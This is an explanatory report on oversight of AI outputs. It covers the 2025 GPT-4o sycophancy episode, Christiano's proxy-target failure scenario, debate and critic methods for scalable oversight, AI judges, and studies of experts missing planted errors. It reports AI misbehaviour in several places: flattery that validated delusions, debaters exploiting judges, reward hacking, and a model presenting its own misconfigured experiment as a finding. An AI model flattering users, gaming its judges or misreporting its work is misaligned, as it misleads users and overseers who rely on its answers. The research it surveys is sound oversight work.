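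On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the chatbot began to praise almost any idea uncritically and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI explained the problem in two statements, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

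The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

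Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process. The company weighed its testers' unease against the good results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

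OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old model back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025). The episode lasted five days from the start of the launch to the end of the rollback.

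The public thus helped expose a model it had approved of in testing. Opinion may have changed partly because a thumbs-up rates only a single reply. A compliment on one's business plan is pleasant the first time, but it means little once the chatbot has praised every plan. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which fits this explanation. Averaging may also have hidden some objections, since the overall rating would still be good if most test users mildly enjoyed the flattery and a few found it alarming.

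This case is more realistic than the experiment by Wen and colleagues but much less precise. OpenAI published no ratings or error rates, and it reported no test that separated the effect of the thumbs-up reward from the effects of the other changes. The case is strong evidence that users' approval can fail to reveal a fault. The evidence that approval caused the fault is weaker and consists mainly of OpenAI's own judgement.

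### Why ordinary users could see it

OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the change to be subtle. But the decline showed in the form of the answers, so a user could notice that ChatGPT was gushing without knowing medicine or law.

Users also often knew enough to judge the answers themselves. Someone who types in a deliberately bad idea knows that the praise is undeserved. They can then post a screenshot, and strangers can easily see the problem, but most of those strangers would not notice a slightly wrong drug dose in a screenshot.

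The flattery also appeared across many subjects and arrived within two days, so people could compare the new replies with ones they remembered from the week before. If it had grown a little each month for two years, they would have had no such contrast. People could also compare the replies with OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. It has a section against sycophancy, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025).

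Users as a whole noticed the fault, but some of the people it could harm most may have been among the last to see it. The update also made ChatGPT more likely to validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive acts. Someone who is furious with a relative may see a reply that takes their side as perceptive, and someone with a delusion will have trouble recognising that the chatbot is reinforcing it.

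The outcome could have been different if the update had made advice on tax or medicines wrong more often but also warmer and better argued. Users' ratings might have risen, as they did in the worked example above, and people online would have had little to laugh at. OpenAI had tests for hallucination, but it had used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. After the rollback, it promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. A decline with another cause, such as a software fault, would at least not have come from training the model to please the people judging its answers.

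### Christiano's argument

In 2019 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, described a much larger version of this problem in *What failure looks like*. He starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Trial and error can find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It is not enough to help Bob find out whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick result shows whether the help has succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to make people feel less uncertain than to increase their knowledge, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime.

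Machine learning can search through far more strategies than people can, so Christiano expects it to widen this gap. In his scenario, society will give AI systems targets that stand in for what it wants, such as profits for companies or a low number of complaints for the police. At first, results will improve on both the targets and the real goals. Later, the systems will find easier ways to reach the targets, such as hiding the police's failures and suppressing complaints.

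People will notice some of these failures and fix the targets, which is roughly what OpenAI did when it added a test for sycophancy. But Christiano thinks that as the systems become more complex, the repairs will become too difficult for people to reason through. People will then rely on AI for the repairs too, and judge them by some other easily measured target. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and informed observers would honestly disagree about whether the situation was good.

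The essay is a forecast and offers no data. One reason to doubt it is that people have usually noticed when a powerful method solves the wrong problem. When the mathematician George Dantzig planned his own diet with an optimisation method he had invented in the 1940s, the first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods and tried again. But this mistake was easy to catch because anyone can see that nobody should drink that much vinegar. If the method had searched for the diet that *sounded* healthiest to Dantzig, the result would never have included so much vinegar, and he might have happily followed a bad diet.

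Another objection is that organisations that chase the wrong target suffer for it. A company that maximises this month's sales by misleading its customers may lose them next year. This is a good objection where customers eventually find out what they bought, but it is much weaker for credence goods, because their buyers never find out.

A third objection is that a capable model may learn what people meant by their ratings as well as what earned a high score. Chandna and colleagues' results give this some support. Their reward model was trained on general human preferences, yet when both it and the model being trained could read the whole passage, training made the answers more accurate. Developers can also help raters judge better, for example with a second model that criticises the first model's answers. But in Chandna and colleagues' experiment, the passage contained the evidence for the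 right answer. It is unknown whether training on approval would still improve accuracy on questions where nobody has such a passage to consult.

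## Debate, critique and AI judges as help for non-experts

If raters approve wrong answers because they cannot check them, developers can try to help them check better. This is part of the wider problem of **scalable oversight**, which means supervising an AI system on tasks where it has more expertise than its supervisors. Some proposed methods have models argue with each other, or criticise each other's answers, in front of a human judge. Others replace the human judge with another model.

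### Tests that experts grade

A method for non-experts is hard to test because the people using it cannot tell whether it worked. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this called "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task that a model could do better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who then grade the result.

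Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3. The model had learned from far more medical text than any ordinary person reads, but also from a great deal of nonsense, and by default it wrote like a random internet user. Cotra asked whether people with no medical training could get only the good advice out of it. Doctors could check the results afterwards. The hope is to find a method reliable enough in such tests that people can trust it when there are no doctors to check.

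A commenter on Cotra's post was doubtful, because people have faced this problem for centuries. For example, a business owner who knows no law needs a good contract from a lawyer who does not know exactly what the owner wants. An owner who also knew the law would usually get a better contract. The experiments with mechanics and dentists also support this doubt. But a non-expert can do things with a model that a client cannot do with a lawyer, such as asking the same question fifty times or having two copies argue against each other.

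Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a small version of the test with the simplest possible method, letting people chat with an unreliable model however they liked. One group answered exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a short story of some 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. The researchers used answer keys in place of experts. With the model's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

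These results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who did too well alone to count as a non-expert (84% on the exam questions, compared with 57% for the others). In the later medical trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public gained nothing from newer models. They had to work out what to tell the model about a patient, whereas Bowman's participants had a clear question and a list of possible answers.

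The two tasks also created two kinds of non-expert. Someone who has not had time to read a story will understand a sentence the model quotes from it, but someone who has never studied law may not understand the relevant rule even with the statute in front of them. Most people who ask a chatbot about their medicines or tax lack knowledge of the subject, but much of the early research on debate tested people who lacked only access to a text.

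### A debate, turn by turn

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a false argument once the other model points it out, rather than find it alone. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than to refute.

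Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. One was supersonic aircraft. The judge had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market, which is true, or was about exploratory research, which is false. The procedure was as follows:

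1. The judge picks a statement and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. Someone who thinks that no supersonic airliner ever flew will probably pick exploratory research.
2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defend one of the statements in up to 100 words. They write at the same time, so neither can see the other's opening.
3. Each copy reads what the other wrote and replies. They then do this once more, which makes three turns each.
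4. The judge reads the whole debate, picks a statement again and gives a new confidence.

Debate could help non-expert judges by giving them facts they lack. Suppose the debater on the false side opens by saying, correctly, that Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, before it had flown. The opponent replies that Concorde was carrying paying passengers by 1976, and that a 1973 American rule banned civilian aircraft from flying at supersonic speed over land. A judge who had never heard of Concorde now has the missing fact. But if the first debater insists that Concorde was only an experimental aircraft, the judge has to decide whom to believe, like any novice faced with two experts who disagree.

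Researchers usually compare debate with **consultancy**, in which a judge can question a single model that argues for one answer. They assign the model the wrong answer half the time.

### Hidden texts and missing knowledge

The most encouraging early results came from judges who could not read the text being debated. Carro and colleagues recount that in 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a story hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) then found that using stronger models as debaters helped weaker judges, especially when the researchers had selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness.

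A persuasive model helped judges when another model could argue against it, but misled them when it was the only adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger single advisers ("consultants") and became less accurate as a result.

Debate is well suited to questions about a text the judge has not read, because a debater can settle many points by quoting a sentence that any reader would understand. Even so, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that the style of the arguments alone shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points among 369 people judging debates about detective stories they had not read.

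Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried debate on a much wider range of tasks, with weak AI models as the judges. When the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer the question alone. According to Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues have since found that debate without a hidden text helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling which answers are right.

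Studies have now tested people who lack knowledge of the subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. The table shows the results for those whose views matched mainstream science. Carro and colleagues tested 507 people in five experiments and arranged each group so that about half began with a false belief about the subject.

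| Experiment | Help | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate beat a single adviser both times, but the gain from 41.3% to 57.6% probably overstates its benefit. The people who saw debates happened to start ten points lower than those who saw a single adviser, and they finished only nine points ahead. With about a hundred people in each group, that nine-point difference could easily be due to chance.

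The score is also modest for a choice between two answers, where tossing a coin gives 50%. If a judge is equally accurate whichever answer is true, it amounts to a discrimination of 0.15. If a chatbot's errors doubled from 10 to 20 in 100 answers and its users judged a debate about every answer, they would reject one or two more answers per 100 than before. Weighted voting would raise that increase to about three, but each answer would then need several judges.

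Judges had some idea of when they were right. Across the debate experiments, 61% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75% of those made by people who were at least 85% confident afterwards. A developer could keep the confident judgements and send the rest to an expert, but the rest would be nearly three-quarters of the total.

The comparison with consultancy also has a weakness, because a real chatbot does not argue for the wrong answer half the time. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, someone who simply believes it will get far more right answers than someone who judges debates with 58% accuracy. Debate is more useful when nobody knows how much to trust the model, or when developers need a training signal.

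Results from training models through debate are mixed so far. Carro and colleagues cite two studies. In the first, by Kenton and colleagues in 2026, models trained through debate did less "reward hacking" (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. In the second, by Wells and colleagues, debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

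*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. In all four, overseers succeeded less often as the other system grew stronger, but at a given gap in ability they succeeded most often in debate.

### Critics that look for errors

A simpler method is to have one model answer and another look for mistakes. The judge sees the question, the answer and the criticism, then decides whether the criticism is sound. This could make the judge's task easier. For example, a reader who would never notice that a program fails on an empty list can test that case once a critic suggests it.

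Critics also raise false objections, which matter most when the model is usually right. Suppose ten out of 100 answers are wrong, and a reader working alone would flag 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Suppose also that a critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. The reader cannot tell good objections from bad ones, so they accept half of the objections to answers they would not have flagged alone.

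| | Reader alone | Reader with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (of 10) | 4 | 6.4 |
| Right answers flagged (of 90) | 9 | 21.2 |
| Discrimination | 0.30 | 0.41 |

With the critic, the reader catches over 50% more errors but also rejects more than twice as many right answers. The share of flags that are justified falls from about three in ten to fewer than one in four. Counting the errors people find with a critic is therefore not enough, because a critic that objected to everything would help them find the most. The critic does make a decline in answer quality slightly easier to notice. If errors doubled, the reader would flag about four more answers in 100, compared with three more without the critic.

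How much an objection helps a non-expert depends largely on whether they can check it. In a study by Si and colleagues, for instance, readers judged claims no more accurately with ChatGPT's arguments for and against them than with Wikipedia passages. An objection that leads to a simple test, like the empty list, helps a non-expert much more than one that cites a principle of contract law.

Developers also have to train the critic. Bowman and colleagues describe a family of methods in which people supervise the critic much as they supervise the model, by giving feedback on what it writes. This can recreate the original problem with the critic, because raters who cannot tell sound objections from unsound ones may reward objections that merely sound expert.

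### AI judges in place of experts

Experts are expensive and an AI judge can read thousands of answers quickly, so developers would like AI to do all the judging. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges as well as to people. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% accuracy with the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72% to 48%, which is no better than guessing, so some judges are more accurate without the arguments.

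In those debates the researchers knew which statement was true. Judgements are harder to delegate when even experts can't be sure of the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose between proposals for AI safety research. Nobody can know for certain which proposal is better until someone has done the work, and perhaps not even then, so the test measures agreement with experienced researchers.

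Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them read each proposal, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale while reporting strong confidence. To estimate how well humans would do, they drew a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers in the other discussion. The same proposal scored higher 77% of the time.

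Of the 19 models Baig and colleagues tested, the best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, and the worst on about 41%. Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would be expected to score around 60%. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it spent less effort on reasoning, which is one sign that it was doing more than guessing when it scored 60%.

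Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance here, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with humans, because Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions.

Before they talked to each other, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The human figure of 77% applies to pairs chosen because somebody had a strong and confident preference, so it is little guide to how well experts judge close cases. A reader of *TASTE* objected in a comment that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to form a considered view, because the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. A model may also sometimes be right when it disagrees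 with the researchers.

Models do much better at research when they can see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments on eight AI research problems and used the results to design the next ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score. In that test, a bad idea soon produces a bad result, which the model can learn from. A model choosing between two proposals on paper gets no such feedback, and neither does an AI judge checking many of the answers that non-experts would most like checked.

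### Why more judges may not help

If one AI judge is unreliable, taking a vote among several works well when their mistakes are unrelated. The table compares two hypothetical groups of judges, each of whom is right 70% of the time overall. In the first group, the judges err independently. In the second, they share a misconception that makes them all wrong on one question in five, and on the rest each is independently right 87.5% of the time.

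| Number of judges | Majority right, unrelated mistakes | Majority right, shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 7 | 87% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

In the last column, the correlation between any two judges' mistakes is about 0.58, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Three judges help almost as much as before, but no number of judges can exceed 80% accuracy. When all seven judges with the shared misconception agree, their verdict is right only 61% of the time, less often than a single judge's, yet a user who saw seven models agree would naturally be more confident.

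The models that took the *TASTE* test, for example, all gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' scores rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Taking a vote among those models would not have removed the bias.

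People can share errors as well. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience predicted the results of 50 A/B tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. The paper attributes this to shared errors, which may be correct, but voting does not improve accuracy when each judge is no better than chance, even if their mistakes are unrelated.

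Carro and colleagues found that going from three AI judges to seven made no significant difference, whether the judges just voted or discussed the debate first. The study's instructions gave nearly half of the judges a false belief, which kept the scores low. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that was alone in having the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge that was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. When the panels mixed models from different companies, the pattern reversed, with figures of 19% and 26%. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%.

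A non-expert who wants a second opinion from an AI should ask a different model, not the same one again, and should treat disagreement as more informative than agreement. A second model is most likely to expose a decline that affects only the first, such as one caused by a software fault. If both models have learned the same mistake from the same text, they will both repeat it.

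## What specialists miss in their own fields

Most of these methods rely on human experts at some point, either to grade a test or to settle cases that a debate leaves in doubt. They assume that an expert will recognize a wrong answer. Researchers have tested this assumption much as they tested lay readers, by hiding known errors in what the experts read.

### Hidden errors in research reports

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested experts on "deep research" reports, which AI systems write after searching the web and reading many documents. The experts were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the area they checked. The researchers chose students over professors because professors in a pilot study had often been less familiar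 with the fine details.

The conditions favoured the experts. Each wrote six research questions in their own specialty, AI systems wrote reports on them, and the expert picked the three reports they felt most confident about. They knew that some of the claims they were checking were hidden tests and their full pay depended on passing. But there were apparently only five experts, since the test set has 15 reports and each expert took three.

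About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew. Most of these were real sentences from the reports with one detail changed. In a report on antibiotic resistance in soil, one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells became one per 300. Another altered sentence credited each of two papers with the other's finding. The remaining tests were true, narrow statements that the researchers had checked against the cited source.

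Working alone, the experts judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they reported high confidence. This score mostly reflects how often they caught errors, because 120 of the 143 claims were planted errors. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The experts judged 87 claims correctly. If they accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, or 53%. If they rejected all the true claims, they caught 87 errors, or 73%. They therefore missed at least a quarter of the errors and perhaps almost half.

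The experts probably missed errors more because the errors were hard to notice than because they lacked knowledge. About a month after the study, the researchers showed them the hidden claims and explained how they had made them, and the experts agreed with the intended verdict 99.3% of the time. Agreeing with an answer is easier than finding it, but this suggests that the experts knew enough to recognise most of the errors. A single report can contain hundreds of claims, and one difficult claim can take hours to check because the evidence is scattered across several papers. In the pilot study, people concentrated well on the first few claims and then got worse.

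### From finding errors to settling disputes

Over the next three rounds, Huang and colleagues had an AI checker examine the claims. When its verdict differed from an expert's, the expert read its explanation and decided whether to change their own. The experts did not know how good the checker was, and were warned in their instructions that both they and the checker had made mistakes. The checker improved each round, and the last two rounds used the team's own system, DeepFact-Eval.

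| Round | AI checker | Hidden claims judged correctly | Claims needing expert work | Share of experts' total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | about 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The experts were selective about the checker's challenges, accepting 80% of the good ones and 17% of the bad ones. Before round 1 they had 56 hidden claims wrong. The checker was right about 40 of these, and the experts accepted its correction on 32. On another 23 claims the expert was right and the checker wrong, and the experts gave way on four. The checker alone would have scored about 73%, and the combination did better than the experts or the checker alone.

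An expert reading alone has to work out which of hundreds of sentences are suspicious before looking for evidence against them. In the new role, the expert starts with one doubtful sentence, a specific objection and some sources to open. Specialist knowledge then helps most in deciding which explanation fits the research better. In one case outside the main test, a report included the claim that researchers had proposed training special models to grade long texts. DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim because a cited paper described earlier work that way. A human annotator rejected it after finding that the earlier work had only used existing models as judges.

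Auditing cannot fix an error that the expert and the checker share. In round 1, both were wrong about 16 hidden claims, and all 16 errors remained afterward. Their agreement makes such a claim look settled, though a better checker may reopen it later.

Some of the improvement may have come from the experts taking a second look. They returned to disputed claims over several rounds, and no comparison group reread its own verdicts without help from AI. The steady rise also combines the benefits of auditing and better checkers.

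### How realistic the planted errors were

Huang and colleagues modelled the planted errors on mistakes they had seen in real reports. After the audits, the experts also judged 27% of the claims without planted errors to be unsupported, although the researchers had deliberately selected claims for the test set that were important or looked risky.

Some natural errors closely resemble the planted ones. One report said that language students who felt positive emotions such as hope were more engaged, while anxiety reduced participation. The study it described had not separated positive from negative emotions. Another report claimed that a 2024 HIV prevention trial had found that 75% of American participants preferred injections to daily pills. The trial was still running, and the cited press release did not mention it.

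But the researchers could plant only errors that they could confirm without specialist knowledge, which favours errors that can be checked against a source. A report can also mislead by leaving out a large study that contradicts it, and it may then contain no false sentence for a checker to catch. Reports also make claims that existing evidence cannot settle. One called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects in changing conditions, and the expert could only mark this inconclusive because recent reviews had not established it.

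Experts probably miss more errors of these kinds than the test suggests, though the test did not measure this. They may also read less carefully in ordinary work, where false claims are much rarer than among the hidden tests and their pay does not depend on finding them.

### Scientists reading about their own papers

Scientists should be the best judges of answers about their own papers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, to each write questions about three of their own papers. A system built on Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small open model, answered the questions from the text of the papers. The scientists first commented freely on the answers, then went through a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors.

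Without prompting, all ten scientists noticed that the model had misunderstood something in a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one to three mentioned any given type of hallucination, such as invented numbers, equations or references. One deliberately checked the references, and another noticed a mistake only because it was in their own name. With the checklist, eight reported false citation details according to the paper's table, although its text names only five.

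A layperson who looked up the references could have caught errors that the papers' own authors missed. Experts tend to read for the science, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that these authors were short of time and did not know that models often invent references.

The study does not show what share of errors the scientists missed, because it counts how many of them mentioned each type of error, and some may have received answers without that type. No group read the answers twice without a checklist, so the second reading may explain part of the improvement. The scientists found the full checklist tiring, which would limit its use in everyday work. A newer model would probably invent fewer references, so experts would have to look for subtler errors.

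### Doubts that do not change the verdict

Experts can also suspect an error without showing it in their work. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience rated twelve educational videos on ten aspects of quality, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had planted errors in some of the AI's scores, not in the videos, by changing those scores by at least two points on a five-point scale.

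The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted wrong scores for teaching quality and 10% of the AI's correct ones. The difference between these rates gives a discrimination of 0.34. They caught 29% of the planted errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. Teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the raters agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores, so some of the missed errors may have seemed reasonable to them.

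The raters rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. This is partly reassuring, because keeping one's own score is often the right response to a bad suggestion. But it makes a decline in the AI's accuracy hard to see in the finished work. Suppose the AI's errors rose from 10 to 20 in 100 scores. At these rates, the raters would privately disagree with about 17 scores instead of 13, but they would revise 17.8 of their own instead of 17.4. A manager who saw only the revisions would have no reason to think anything had changed. Asking experts whether they agree with the AI and recording their answers would be more informative.

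All twelve raters also accepted a real error in a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The video said that DNA replicates in prophase I, but it replicates before the division begins. The AI judge caught this. One rater admitted to not knowing enough biology to judge. The others may have felt qualified because they knew how to teach, but they needed to know biology to catch this error.

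### Experts in neighbouring fields

In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, Mars (2026) argues that experts are especially vulnerable to error just outside their own field. Years of practice teach them to recognise patterns quickly and to trust that recognition. If a problem in a neighbouring field uses the same vocabulary, the recognition feels just as reliable even when the underlying causes differ. A tax adviser reading an answer about another country's sales tax might see the usual terms for exemptions and refunds and not realise that the rules behind them are different.

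According to Mars, thinking harder may not help experts, because they reason with the same ideas that caused the mistake. A novice feels unsure and may look the matter up. The danger is greatest when people expect a quick verdict and the expert learns of mistakes late or never. Mars predicts that experts will do worse than novices on problems that resemble the ones they know but work differently.

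The paper is theoretical and does not test that prediction. Some of the evidence it cites supports only a weaker claim. For example, it mentions research in which surgeons recommended surgery far more often than internists did for the same cases. This shows that training influences recommendations, but not that a novice would have chosen better.

The pilot study for *DeepFact* offers a little direct evidence. Specialists in training language models by reinforcement learning checked reports on how models use retrieved documents, and specialists in retrieval checked reports on reinforcement learning. They were often slower and made more mistakes than specialists in the report's exact subject. Both subjects belong to research on language models, so an outsider would probably consider either kind of specialist qualified to check both. The comparison does not show that people working outside their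 exact subject did worse than novices.

Asking another expert may not solve the problem either. In the same pilot, second annotators from slightly different specialties often deferred to the first, so their agreement made a verdict look more reliable without making it more accurate.

The practical difficulty for chatbot users is knowing where their expertise ends. A cardiologist knows not to judge an answer about bridge design, but may feel able to judge one about how a heart drug affects the kidneys. Mars's argument is a much better reason to be careful in such cases than to prefer a novice's opinion.

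### Grading whole pieces of work

Experts may be more reliable when they judge a complete piece of work against a written standard. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. Its October 2026 round used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored each model by the share of the requirements for a human employee that its work met (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

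In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their work, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only that conclusion in a polished report might have believed it, but someone who runs such experiments would know to ask why so many runs had failed.

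*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the next round, which included newer models. None of the six models met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that led Epoch's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. A model could therefore rank high on the index and still produce work that an expert would not accept.

With so few tasks, one result can noticeably change an average, and another organisation might value different things. The scores also do not measure how many errors the graders missed, since a false claim they believed would have counted in the model's favour. Hidden tests with known answers could measure this, as they did in *DeepFact*.

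### Whether using AI weakens the skill to check it

Experts can catch errors only while they keep the necessary skills, and using AI may weaken those skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some clinics use AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but the doctor still has to be able to find the growths it misses.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

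The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors might have found fewer growths because they were busier or more tired. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced people to lose a skill. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations after the change, a smaller share than they had found without it before. That difference could be due to chance, or to a change in workload or patients.

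The results are still a reason to test doctors regularly without AI. If their skill does fall, they will miss more of the AI's mistakes, and an AI that is getting worse may seem as good as before.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gives stronger evidence about people who are still learning. In this randomised experiment, 52 programmers completed tasks with a code library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults in code. This shows that people learned less with AI, not that they lost skills they already had. It still matters for checking AI answers, because learners become the experts who do the checking. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who let it do the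 work, but they chose how to use it, so the more curious ones may simply have learned more.

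## How professions catch errors: court filings, news audits and mathematics

When one specialist misses an error, an opponent, a rival or a colleague who reads the same work may still find it. Besides knowledge, that reader needs a reason to look and the time to do it, and then has to publish the finding where others will see it. Lawyers, journalists and mathematicians differ a great deal in these respects.

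### Invented cases in court

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to show that the law supports their arguments, and chatbots sometimes invent such decisions. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. As Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

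Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by AI. It held 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

Most penalties for lawyers are modest. Vaquill AI found dollar amounts for 158 of the American lawyers' cases, and the median was $3,000 and the maximum about $110,000. Courts tend to be harsher on lawyers who hide the mistake. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that the penalties might have been lighter if the lawyers had admitted using AI and apologised when they corrected their brief.

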